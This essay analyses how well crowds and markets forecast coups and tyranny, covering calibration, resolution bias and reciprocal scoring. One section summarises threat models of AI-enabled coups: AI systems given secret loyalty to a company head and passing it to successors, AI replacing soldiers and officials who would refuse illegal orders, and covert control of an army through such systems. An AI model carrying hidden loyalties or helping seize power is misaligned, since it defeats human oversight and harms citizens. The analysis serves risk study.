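Questions about coups usually have short deadlines, and the date on which power changed hands tends to be clear. Some have therefore already resolved, unlike the questions about 2100 or life after AGI. None of the resolved questions involves AI, but they give some idea of how well crowds predict seizures of power.

### Madagascar and the 28%

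RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2024) opened in August 2024 with a six-month horizon. For a coup to count, plotters had to remove the leadership, take control of the government and the military, and hold on without immediate and significant resistance. A leader illegally staying in power would also count, but a popular uprising or legal changes that infringed on democracy would not. The question drew 95 forecasters and stayed open for more than 13 months, until it resolved Yes based on events in Madagascar, with the crowd's forecast at 28%.

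The resolution note gives the date of the event as "Sunday, 12 September 2025". The month is wrong, since 12 September was a Friday and the protests that led to the coup began on 25 September. Reporter.gr's *Μαδαγασκάρη σε κρίση* reports that CAPSAT, an elite army unit, claimed command of the armed forces on Sunday 12 October. Two days later, minutes after parliament voted to impeach President Andry Rajoelina, Colonel Michael Randrianirina announced that the military had taken power, according to TRT World's *Madagascar coup*. The question closed as of 12 October because its rules backdate a successful coup to the day it began.

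Even this case was debatable. Euronews' *Crise em Madagáscar intensifica-se após dissolução do parlamento* (2025) reported that CAPSAT denied staging a coup while it appointed new military chiefs. The soldiers had also joined a mass uprising, and uprisings don't count under the criteria.

The crowd's forecasts moved in the wrong direction. They were between 41% and 54% at the end of seven scored periods up to April 2025, and no successful coup happened in the six months after any of those dates. They had dropped to 28% by the time one did. The crowd's average Brier score over the eight forecasts is 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. But the six-month windows overlap, so seven of the eight results come from one long period without a successful coup.

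One participant explained his forecast on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site. Africa had averaged 1.65 successful coups a year from 1960 to 2023. If coups arrive independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−λ)

This gives 81% for a year. He halved it to get 40% for six months. That was a mistake, because two half-years at 40% would give only 64% for the full year (1 − 0.6²). Halving the rate in the formula instead gives 56%, close to the crowd's initial forecast.

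The later fall to 28% had some justification, because forecasters could reasonably suspect that coups had become less frequent. Africa's last successful coup before Madagascar's was in Gabon in August 2023, and at the historical rate of 1.65 a year, a gap that long has only about a 3% chance. However, allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab*, by the head of a team that compiles data on coups, counts ten successful coups in Africa since 2020, including Madagascar's, which is about 1.7 a year and almost exactly the historical rate.

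### Who moved the Coup-o-meter

The other resolved question, on which Metaculus forecasters gave 9%, depended on a dial on the website Coup-o-meter (2021). The site was a project of Dissent & Company, a group of designers and organizers who make tools for political campaigns. They defined a coup as an undemocratic seizure of power backed by violence or the threat of it, and set the dial by watching the news for "trends and momentum". They moved it towards a coup when President Trump said he might not accept defeat, and back when the media called the election for Joe Biden.

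Experts disagreed about how to classify the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois that maintains a dataset of coups, classed it as an attempted coup, concluding that one or more groups had tried to intervene in the transition to extend Trump's time in office. In *Was the U.S. Capitol riot really a coup?*, the coup scholar Naunihal Singh argued that it was not a coup on the evidence then available, stressing that the rioters lacked the protection of state authority. If Singh had resolved the question, 9% would have looked too high.

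### Why two outcomes say little about calibration

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 28% chance happen about 28% of the time. If both forecasts were right and the events were unrelated, the chance of two Yes results was 0.28 × 0.09, or about 2.5%. This low figure is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it seems, because the RAND question stayed open until a coup happened, so its last forecast was always likely to come just before a Yes.

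Even without that problem, two results are far too few. It would take about 55 independent questions at 28% for the share of Yes results to usually land within 12 points of 28%. Far fewer resolved coup questions than that are easy to find.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup in Africa within six months, RAND | 28% | 95 | Yes |
| Coup-o-meter shows at least an attempted coup, Metaculus | 9% | 96 | Yes |
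| Rajoelina flees or loses office by April 2026, Good Judgment Open | 62% | 20 | Yes |
| Coup in Africa or Latin America before May 2025, Metaculus | 25% | 22 | No |
| Coup in Africa or Latin America before February 2026, Metaculus | 51% (November 2025) | 14 | Yes |

The third row comes from Good Judgment Open's *Will Andry Rajoelina either flee Madagascar or cease to be its president?* and the fourth from Metaculus' *Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America* (2025). The last forecast comes from a sidebar to a question on Cameroon by rduubs (2023). The forecasts add up to 1.75 expected Yes results, and there were four. Crowds may well underestimate coups, but two of the four Yes results come from the same week in Madagascar.

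Chance also plays a large part in whether an attempt succeeds. In June 2026, 30 forecasters on another Metaculus question put the probability of a coup in Africa or Latin America by 1 September at 35%. On 29 August, soldiers fought for several hours in Niger's capital before the junta's forces regained control, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). If the coup had succeeded, the question would have resolved Yes. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), which uses the Cline Center's data, counts 376 successful and 463 failed coups in 10,764 observations, so about 45% of attempts succeeded.

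Statistical models offer far more resolved forecasts than crowds do. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* describes models that forecast coups worldwide, with tests on every year from 2010 to 2019. The tests measure the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a country that had a coup received a higher score than one that didn't. This measures how well the models rank countries but not how well calibrated their probabilities are, since halving every probability would leave the result unchanged.

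Rarity is another difficulty. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) used 13 years of monthly data on up to 168 countries, which contained 45 events. That is roughly one event in every 600 country-months, so a model that always predicted "no change" would be right 99.8% of the time.

### Where forecasters expect coups

Metaculus' question *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* covers 73 countries, so it will eventually provide a much better test. The probabilities in a copy with figures from January 2025 add up to about 10.8, so forecasters expected around 11 of the countries to have a successful coup.

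| Country | Chance of a successful coup before 2040, January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Haiti | 69% |
| Mali | 68% |
| Libya, Afghanistan | 60% |
| Thailand | 38% |
| Chad | 37% |
| North Korea | 9.7% |
| United States, India | 2% |
| China, United Arab Emirates, Germany | 1% |

Mali, Chad and Thailand have all had coups since 2014. Haiti, Libya and Afghanistan have high forecasts because their governments are weak or contested. Democracy itself doesn't seem to matter much to forecasters, since they gave China and the United Arab Emirates the same 1% as Germany. By June 2026, with 166 forecasters, Syria had the highest forecast on Metaculus at 81%, up from 42%.

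Research on coups broadly supports these habits. IGCC's *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali* notes that coups are more likely in countries that have had attempts before. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* finds that growth, inflation and poverty are weak predictors on their own. It finds that economic decline matters mainly when it erodes institutions, for instance when a government can no longer pay its soldiers.

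But a list can only test forecasts about the countries on it. This one leaves out Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, which all had coups between 2021 and 2023. It also leaves out Madagascar, which was not among the top 20 answers on Manifold's *Which country will have a coup d'état during 2025* in August 2025, two months before its coup.

### How AI could replace a plotter's supporters

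A coup has always needed some soldiers to take part and others to stand aside. *AI-enabled coups* argues that mature democracies rarely face coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. It describes three ways AI systems more capable than top human experts could remove this obstacle.

Leaders could replace people with AI systems openly loyal to them. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey his orders. A government rushing to match a rival might deploy such robots without deciding how they should respond to illegal orders. In the civil service, AI systems would carry out instructions that officials might have refused or leaked.

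The head of an AI company could also have its AI workforce build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors. If the armed forces later bought systems descended from these, he could order a coup without having held any military post. AI systems trained to deceive already exist, but their deception is basic and easy to discover. The danger grows if AI does nearly all the development work and outside auditors have weaker tools than the company.

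The remaining danger is that a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy. They could use it to take over the state's military robots or secretly build their own. They wouldn't need to defeat a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

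Suppose a coup plot needs ten officers, each with a 50% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten join is about one in 1,000. If AI takes over the work of eight of them, the chance that the other two both join is one in four. Real officers watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win, so one in 1,000 is too low. But a country's long record without coups may mostly reflect how hard it is to recruit supporters, and that record becomes much less useful for forecasting once a plotter no longer needs them.

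The record of past coups is still of some use in forecasting. Few leaders may want to seize power even when they can, and the record still applies until militaries and governments deploy such systems. AI could even make coups harder if it reliably refused illegal orders, which is why *AI-enabled coups* recommends training it to follow the law and buying military AI from several suppliers. The effect on a forecast depends on how likely each of these futures is. Suppose an American coup before 2040 has a 2% chance if soldiers remain human and a 10% chance if the military automates widely, and there is a one-in-five chance that it does. The overall chance is then 3.6%, and more than half of it comes from the automation scenario, whose probabilities can't be estimated from past coups.

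The countries of concern would also be different for AI-enabled coups. Recent coups and weak institutions point to Mali and Haiti, but the most capable AI is in the United States and China, which are near the bottom of Metaculus' list.

### A question that could be resolved

A general web search found no question about an AI-enabled coup on a forecasting platform, although Manifold, Polymarket or Kalshi may have one that is harder to find. The closest, will_aldred's question on AI companies as military powers, doesn't require a coup. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, at 59% with ten traders in an undated copy, covers aggression or threats by one state against another "explicitly due to" the target's advances in AI. That wording works when a government announces its reasons, but someone who used AI to seize power would have strong reasons to hide AI's role.

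A question on AI-enabled coups therefore has to specify what the AI did. One possible version is *Will an AI-enabled coup succeed in a country of at least 10 million people before 2040?*, with these rules:

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Takeover | One person or a group of at most 100 unlawfully gains or keeps effective control of a national government and its armed forces for 30 days, with or without formal office |
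| Role of AI | AI systems did work that would otherwise have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials or engineers, and the takeover would probably have failed without it |
| Evidence | Documents, system logs, physical evidence or testimony from at least two independent sources; the new rulers' own claims are not enough |
| Resolver | Five experts on coups and AI security, from five countries and named when the question opens; three must find it more likely than not that the takeover and the role of AI both meet the rules |
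| Deadline | The takeover begins before 1 January 2040; the panel considers evidence published before 1 January 2045 and otherwise rules No |

The Metaculus country list relies on news reports instead of a panel. According to the text on Manifold, a majority of 14 sources, including Reuters, the BBC and the state broadcasters of China and Iran, must unambiguously report a successful coup. News outlets can usually tell that a president has fallen, but they are less likely to establish that he would have survived without the use of autonomous drones.

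Madagascar would resolve No under these rules because soldiers carried out the coup. A coup whose plotters used AI only for planning would also resolve No. This excludes superhuman strategic advice, one of the dangers described in *AI-enabled coups*, but by the 2030s nearly every plotter may ask an AI for advice, and a question that counted this would mostly measure ordinary coups. A junta that seized power with 2,000 soldiers and a few hundred autonomous drones would be harder to classify, because the panel would have to judge whether the soldiers could have succeeded without the drones.

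A bigger weakness is that the question can miss a covert takeover. Suppose the head of an AI company has secretly loyal systems throughout an army and privately threatens the president, who stays in office and signs whatever he is given. The rules cover this because the company head doesn't need a formal post. But the panel will rule No in 2045 unless evidence has come out by then, and the answer will stay No even if an engineer leaks the logs in 2046. A forecaster who gives a 3% chance to an open AI-enabled coup and a 2% chance to a hidden one, and expects one hidden coup in four to come to light in time, should answer 3.5%, although she thinks the chance of a takeover is 5%. A later cut-off for evidence would narrow the gap, but forecasters would wait even longer for their scores.

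The rules also don't cover power accumulated legally. A popular president could replace civil servants with AI systems that obey him, win two landslides with AI-designed campaigns, and persuade parliament to let him rule by decree, all with the courts' approval. The panel would rule No because he had broken no law. If he then used AI-run police to defy a court order to leave office, the panel could rule Yes, but by then he might have held nearly all the power for years.

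Dropping the word "unlawfully" would make the question cover him, but it would also cover any elected government with a large majority and an automated civil service. A separate question could combine criteria for dictatorship with the same rule on the role of AI. The panel would then have to decide whether he would have won those elections without AI, which is much harder to establish than whether robots surrounded a parliament.

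## When the outcome can prevent the question from being resolved

Resolving the proposed question on AI-enabled coups depends on five experts being free to publish their findings. Someone who had just used loyal AI systems to take over a large country might not let them. The more complete the takeover, the less likely a forecasting platform is to record it as a Yes. People who forecast for points or money have a reason to account for this, so their forecasts could be lower than the probability they actually assign to a coup.

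### How a true Yes can go unrecorded

The forecasting platform may no longer exist by the time a question is due to resolve. In the comments on *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a summary of Metaculus forecasts up to 2100, one participant put the chance that Metaculus will still exist in 2100 at 6%. Closure biases forecasts if a tyranny makes it more likely, for example because the new government bans foreign websites or withdraws Kalshi's licence. Ordinary bankruptcy doesn't bias them as long as it is equally likely with and without a tyranny.

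A government could also leave the platform open and pressure whoever resolves the question. It could threaten a Metaculus administrator or the creator of a Manifold market. On Polymarket, holders of UMA tokens vote on disputed outcomes, so a rich enough government or company could buy tokens instead. Small questions have some protection because a dictator is unlikely to care about a market with 14 traders. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that nobody yet cares enough about the US Democracy Threat Index to flood it with extreme forecasts.

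Some questions are resolved using a published index, which a regime could shut down or take over. V-Dem is in Sweden and the EIU is in London, so an American dictator would have little power over either. He would have more power over Freedom House, which is based in Washington, and a world government could control all three. If an index shuts down, administrators look for an equivalent or annul the question. If a regime takes over the index, it can keep publishing ratings that hide the outcome, and the question resolves No on schedule.

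A question can also be impossible to resolve, even if no one lies, because its criteria require permanence. As 80,000 Hours uses the term, stable totalitarianism lasts for centuries or longer, and no one resolving a question in 2100 could confirm that a regime founded in 2060 will last that long. Communist rule in Russia had lasted over 60 years by 1980, but it ended 11 years later. A question writer can ask for a shorter period, such as ten years, but then the question resolves Yes even if the regime collapses in its eleventh year.

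Human extinction is the extreme case. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) was 1%, from about 1,800 forecasters. If the answer is Yes, nobody will be left to resolve the question or receive points. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists a joke market on Manifold about whether an AI that wipes out humanity will resolve the relevant markets correctly. Under a tyranny, people remain and may even get a prompt ruling, but it may be false, so whether a dictator would allow a correct ruling is a serious question.

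### The best forecast for someone who wants points

Let p be the probability that a forecaster honestly gives to an event. Let a be the chance that she receives a score if the event happens, and b the chance that she receives one if it doesn't. If she reports r under the Brier score, she expects a penalty of

pa(1 − r)² + (1 − p)br²

Cases in which nobody receives a score add nothing. The penalty is lowest where pa(1 − r) = (1 − p)br, so her best report is

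r = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a forecaster thinks a takeover has a 10% chance. She expects to receive a score only 20% of the time if it happens, and always if it doesn't. Her best report is then about 2.2%. In 1,000 such questions, she would expect 100 takeovers and receive a score for only 20 of them. She would also receive a score for all 900 questions without a takeover. Of the 920 scored questions, 20 would resolve Yes, or about 2.2%.

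The same result holds for Metaculus' logarithmic score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a paper on forecasts of extreme events, cites a general theorem by Gneiting and Ranjan. If an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best forecast becomes proportional to the weight times the true probability. The paper is mainly about the opposite distortion, in which forecasters do best by exaggerating the risk of disaster because people only look back at forecasts after a disaster happens.

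Only the ratio of a to b affects the best report, which is easier to see with odds:

r / (1 − r) = (a / b) × p / (1 − p)

If Metaculus has a 6% chance of surviving to 2100 with or without a tyranny, the ratio is 1 and forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. If its chance is 6% without a tyranny and 1.2% with one, the ratio is one fifth and the best report is again 2.2%. Forecasters then gain very little by reporting 2.2% instead of what they believe, because they will probably never receive a score.

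The formula can also be used to calculate what forecasters believed from what they reported. In November 2025, Metaculus forecast a 6% chance that an AI company will be a military power five years after AGI. If every forecaster had shaded their answer in this way, the probability they really believed would depend heavily on *a*. The table assumes that forecasters always receive a score if the event doesn't happen.

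| Chance of a score if the event happens | Belief behind a reported 6% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 5% | 56% |

Nobody has measured *a* for these questions, so the table can't be used to correct published forecasts. For some questions, *a* is probably close to 100%. A democratic world government would have no reason to hide its existence, and newspapers in a free country could report that an AI company had built an army.

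### When the ruling is a false No

A platform might instead keep resolving questions after a takeover but rarely tell the truth. Forecasters would then always receive a score, so the best report is the chance that the official ruling is Yes. If t is the chance of a truthful Yes after a takeover, and a false Yes is impossible, this is

r = pt

With a 10% chance of a takeover and a 20% chance of a truthful ruling, the best report is 2%. That is close to the 2.2% for missing scores, but the gap grows as a takeover becomes more likely. A forecaster who is 90% sure of a takeover should report 64% if the risk is that nobody receives a score, but only 18% if the risk is a false No. In the false-No case, she should never report more than 20%, even if she is certain of a takeover, and a report of 6% would correspond to a belief of 30%.

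False alarms have the opposite effect. If there is also a 1% chance that the resolver announces a takeover when none has happened, the best report rises by 0.9 percentage points, to 2.9%. When the honest probability is low and truthful rulings are unlikely, even a small risk of a false Yes makes up for a good part of the missing true Yes rulings.

The chance of a truthful Yes also depends on how fast and visible the takeover is. An index may downgrade a country years before its government has enough power to interfere with the rating. News of tanks around a parliament can spread within minutes, so a question may resolve before the new rulers try to interfere. If the head of an AI company secretly controls a president, resolvers have no such chance to resolve the question truthfully. Forecasts of hidden takeovers should therefore be shaded the most.

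### Money tied up until the deadline

On real-money markets, by contrast, the wait for a payout can keep the prices of unlikely events too high. Even a trader who is certain that a takeover won't happen earns at most about 1.3% a year if she buys No at 95 cents four years before the market pays out. If safe investments pay 4% a year, buying No is worthwhile for her only at about 85 cents or less. The price of Yes could then stay near 15 cents even if every trader thought a takeover was impossible.

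*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No traded at around 96 cents. The 4-cent discount from the $1 payout was more likely compensation for waiting than a sign that traders saw a 4% chance of his return.

Gebele and Matthes model a price as the probability of a payout multiplied by a discount that grows with the time to settlement. To estimate the discount, they looked at Polymarket contracts where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least seven straight days. The highest prices at each distance from settlement implied that traders required an average return of roughly 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method. Near-certain contracts tended to look more underpriced the further they were from settlement, and correcting for the discount removed 48% to 88% of this tendency.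 But traders may have had real doubts about some of these contracts, which would make the required return look too high. Gebele and Matthes also left out contracts that later reversed sharply, so the remaining ones may look safer than they did at the time.

The discount mainly lowers the price of the likelier outcome. A Yes share and a No share together cost a dollar and pay a dollar, so if No is too cheap, Yes must be too expensive. Lowering an unlikely event's price also takes more money than raising it, since No costs 95 cents when Yes costs 5. Prices therefore drift towards 50%. Page and Clemen studied 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former prediction market, and found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points when expiry was more than 100 days away.

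The effect may be smaller than that. Maresca (2026) ran 400 simulated markets, each with ten AI traders, in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* The event's true probability was 5% or 95%, and the traders had to estimate it from private samples. Each market resolved in either four days or two years. The longer wait added only 0.72 points to the average pricing error, compared with about 6 points in theory. This is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because AI traders can behave more rationally than people and these traders never had to wait two years for their money.

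Platforms can reduce the problem by paying interest. Kalshi began paying it on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025 for selected long-dated markets. Maresca reports that their rates in early 2026 were 3.25% and 4%, respectively. At 4%, the trader who buys No at 95 cents would earn about 5.3% a year instead of 1.3% if she is right. In the simulations, interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait and raised the share of traders' wealth in the market from 17% to 62%.

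Interest doesn't remove every reason to avoid a market. The platforms calculate it on the current value of a position, so it falls when the price does, and traders can still lose their whole stake. Gebele and Matthes add that Polymarket's rewards could make other markets worse. A trader who holds both Yes and No in a rewarded market earns 4% at low risk, so she may demand a higher return from markets without rewards.

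Metaculus doesn't have this distortion, and Manifold has it to a lesser degree. Mana can't go into a savings account, but a trader who locks it up until 2100 can't use it in other markets, except through Manifold's loans. A commenter on *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks* suggested that play-money traders care less about waiting, but noted that traders who do account for time end up with more mana, and so more influence on prices.

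Real-money prices can also reflect the risk that Yes never pays even if a takeover happens. If Yes pays only 20% of the time after a takeover and No always pays when there isn't one, the formula gives a Yes price of 2.2 cents for a 10% chance of a takeover, because both sides then have the same expected return. Under the same assumptions, a price of 5 cents could reflect a 21% chance of a takeover, with traders doubting they would be paid. It could also reflect no chance at all, with the cost of waiting for No to pay keeping the price above zero.

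### Do forecasters respond to these incentives?

The best evidence that they do concerns impatience. Most questions about tyranny by 2100 can resolve Yes at any time but can't resolve No until the deadline. A forecaster who prefers early points should therefore give more weight to a Yes, which makes *a* larger than *b* in the earlier formula. Suppose she values a score 3% more for each year sooner it arrives, and thinks any takeover would come in 2046. A score in 2046 is worth 4.9 times as much to her as one in 2100, so if she believes the probability is 10%, her best report is 35%. If she also has only a 20% chance of receiving a score after a takeover, her best report is 9.9%. The two distortions almost cancel out, but only because of the numbers in this example.

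Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, looked for signs of impatience in Metaculus data. They compared 775 yes-or-no questions that had a fixed resolution date, such as those about elections, to 798 that could resolve early only if the answer was Yes. When forecasters gave a 25% chance, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on the others. The difference remained when they compared each of 202 forecasters' predictions across the two types of question and adjusted for topic. For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecaster gave a 32.9% chance on fixed-date questions and 36.4% on the others.

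It is less clear that impatience explains the difference. A forecaster would have to give a Yes about 17% more weight than a No to move from 32.9% to 36.4%. The median forecast horizon in the data was only 118 days. If a Yes typically came two months before a No would have, forecasters would have to value points about 14% less when they arrived two months later, which is far more impatience than interest rates could explain.

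Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that a thinking error could produce the same result, but they consider it unlikely. On a small set of questions that ask whether something will *not* happen, the forecasts were too low instead of too high, as their theory predicts. But forecasters who expect too much change would also produce both patterns, because they would overestimate the chance that a leader falls and underestimate the chance that he stays.

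The study provides little evidence about forecasts as low as most of those on AI and tyranny. The lines that Hoga and Lehmann fitted to the two kinds of question cross at a forecast of about 7%, so there is no sign that a forecast of 6% is more inflated when a Yes can come early. They expect the effect to grow with longer deadlines, but the data included only resolved questions, which left out most long-range ones. For the same reason, the study can't show whether forecasters adjust their forecasts when a Yes might go unrecorded.

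The extinction question gives some indirect evidence. One Metaculus user wrote, only half joking, that the best strategy was to enter the lowest possible probability. If everyone did this, the median would be 0.1%, the lowest forecast Metaculus allows, but in October 2025 it was 1%. Metaculus' track-record-weighted forecast for AI causing extinction or near-extinction by 2100 also rose from 1.56% in June 2022 to 3.39% in September 2023. Forecasters who cared only about points would have had no reason to raise it. But someone who believed 2% and reported 1% would be hard to spot, so this shows only that most forecasters didn't enter the minimum.

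Forecasters had little to gain from giving low forecasts. The participant who put Metaculus' chance of surviving to 2100 at 6% also gave a typical user a 1% chance of being alive then, and a 15% chance of still caring about the points if both survived. Together, these give about a one in 10,000 chance that the points would matter to that user. Another commenter on *some global catastrophic risk estimates* argued that even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh such a small reward, but added that the argument for low forecasts might have some force on questions with shorter deadlines.

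If the incentive is this weak, many long-range forecasts are probably closer to opinions than to bets. A reader of Kendiukhov's list called its markets on human extinction "mana-weighted polls" because many of the traders can't benefit from a Yes. Such a poll can still show what people believe, but it lacks the main advantage of a market, where someone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it.

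### The dispute over markets on democratic decline

The forum post *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* argues that markets understate the danger to American democracy because traders have little incentive to lock up money for years, play money encourages careless bets, and confusing criteria make the prices hard to interpret. It concludes that people deciding whether to work on the problem should rely on political scientists and democracy indices instead.

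A critic pointed out in a reply that the comparison with a savings account doesn't apply to Metaculus or Manifold, which host eight of the nine questions in the post. The only real-money market is the one on Polymarket about whether Donald Trump will win the 2028 election, and a commenter on the earlier post had noted that Polymarket pays 4% interest on it.

The reply also objected that the bias is in the wrong direction to support the post's conclusion. Locked money pulls prices towards 50%, so it makes unlikely events look too likely. In March 2026, the probability of the bad outcome was below 50% on eight of the nine questions. If locked money distorted those eight prices, they overstated the danger. The exception was Manifold's 60% chance of a V-Dem downgrade.

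The post's stronger point is that prices may barely move even when the risk changes a lot. Suppose the cost of waiting keeps a market at 5 cents. The true probability could rise eightfold, from 0.5% to 4%, without giving anyone a reason to trade. The price would be too high throughout, and its steadiness would be weak evidence that the risk hadn't changed. The post goes too far when it treats Manifold's larger price swings as a sign of accuracy, since careless bets would also cause them.

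The possibility that a Yes goes unrecorded is a better reason to suspect that forecasts understate the danger, but it should matter little for the American questions with short deadlines. In March 2026, for example, Metaculus gave a 17% chance of an EIU downgrade before 2030. The EIU could publish a downgrade long before any American government had the power to suppress it. Even if forecasters saw a 10% chance that a downgrade would go unscored, and lowered their forecasts to fully account for it, their actual estimate would be only about 18.5%.

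For questions about permanent or worldwide tyranny, the chance of a truthful ruling could be far lower, which could make forecasts much too low. But the cost of waiting might still make a real-money price too high, and a Metaculus forecast might be too high because forecasters are impatient or expect too much change. Nobody has measured how strong these effects are on questions about tyranny, so we don't generally know whether the forecasts are too high or too low.

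## Ways to score a forecast without waiting for the outcome

A forecast about tyranny in 2100 can't be scored against the outcome for decades, and after a takeover it may never be scored honestly. Researchers and platforms have tried to shorten the wait by scoring forecasters on other people's forecasts, appointing judges for vague questions, or asking about nearer events. Bettors can also pay each other in advance. All of these methods reward forecasters sooner, but most still need someone who is free to tell the truth when the score or payment is due.

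### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will forecast. *Reciprocal Scoring*, a preprint by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), describes the steps. An organiser recruits people with strong track records and splits them into two groups that can't communicate. Both groups forecast the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The organiser then pays forecasters more the closer they came to the other group's median forecast.

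The hope is that both groups will settle on the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that forecasters who expect everyone else to aim for accuracy do best by doing the same. But they could also settle on another answer. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all skip the research and say that pandemics will kill nobody, and none of them would gain by switching alone. Skipping the research stops working if the other two know that one forecaster always does it, and if all three expect research to lead to the same number.

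Karger and colleagues also model a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize. Let x be her best estimate of the truth and m the forecast she expects from the others. If she gives accuracy a weight of α and the prize a weight of π, her best report is

(αx + πm) / (α + π)

Suppose a forecaster thinks an American dictatorship by 2100 has a 20% chance, expects the other group to say 5%, and gives the prize four times as much weight as the truth. She should report 8%. The model avoids this conflict by assuming that everyone's information is right on average, so she expects the others to give the same forecast as she does. If both groups share a false belief, the assumption fails, but the scores look just as good.

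To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, measured by the Brier score, and another competed to come closest to a panel of superforecasters. The control group received prizes at random. The scores below measure error relative to the control group's average, so lower is better.

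| Group | People | Median error, best estimates | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |

The two scoring methods did not differ significantly on best estimates, the main measure (p = 0.40). Ordinary scoring did better on the full range of estimates (p = 0.03), where reciprocal scoring produced about two-thirds as much improvement over the control group.

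This is good evidence that people try harder when they expect a comparison with skilled forecasters, but weaker evidence for using the method on questions about 2100. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters' answers rather than those of a group like themselves. The researchers rewarded the superforecasters for matching what happened, which nobody could do for a panel's forecasts about 2100.

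A second study by Karger and colleagues came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policy options would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and almost 379,000 people died. If both teams were near that median, a forecaster could have predicted the other team's estimate almost perfectly and still been wrong by about 100,000 deaths. For 2021, they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

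Two groups of forecasters who have lived their whole lives in stable democracies might both put the risk of tyranny at 2%, and each would take the other's answer as confirmation.

Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to ignore what only they know. Lehmann's example is a person who recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx but writes "lynx", because that is what others will write. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams make private information rare. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This argument works for a fact in an obscure article, but not for an engineer who has found a secret loyalty in her company's AI systems. If she can't share the discovery, she will score best by forecasting as if she had never made it.

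An advantage for questions about tyranny is that nobody has to rule on the outcome, so the organiser can pay everyone next week, while the country is still free. During a gradual seizure of power, however, forecasters might become afraid to give high probabilities. Even those who felt safe would then expect low probabilities from the other group, and the method would reward them for giving low ones too.

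Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. In one experiment he covers, Gao and colleagues had people play many rounds of a simple game that rewarded matching reports. The players soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while people paid a fixed fee were more truthful. Cheating was easy in this game and honest reporting took no effort, so the result is weaker evidence about hard forecasting questions. In an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues on unlikely events, scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts worked about as well as the Brier score. This result is more encouraging because most forecasts of tyranny also give low probabilities.

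### Who was best at predicting the others

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were roughly half superforecasters and half experts. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams and revised their answers. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024). For questions with deadlines after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The institute scored the predictions about the two groups.

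People who were better at predicting others tended to be less worried. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, compares the most accurate fifth of each group with the group as a whole:

| Group | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
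| All AI experts (about 30) | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts in the top fifth (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

Superforecasters beat experts only at predicting what other superforecasters would say. The two groups were about equally good at predicting what experts would say. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may have done better because they already knew each other's views. Their advantage therefore doesn't show that their low forecasts are right.

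People also tend to assume that others agree with them, which helps those with common views predict the group's forecast. Suppose a group's median forecast of extinction is 0.4%. If two members each assume that everyone shares their view, the one who believes 0.4% will predict the median exactly and the one who believes 10% will be far off. Their scores would be the same whether the true risk was 0.4% or 10%.

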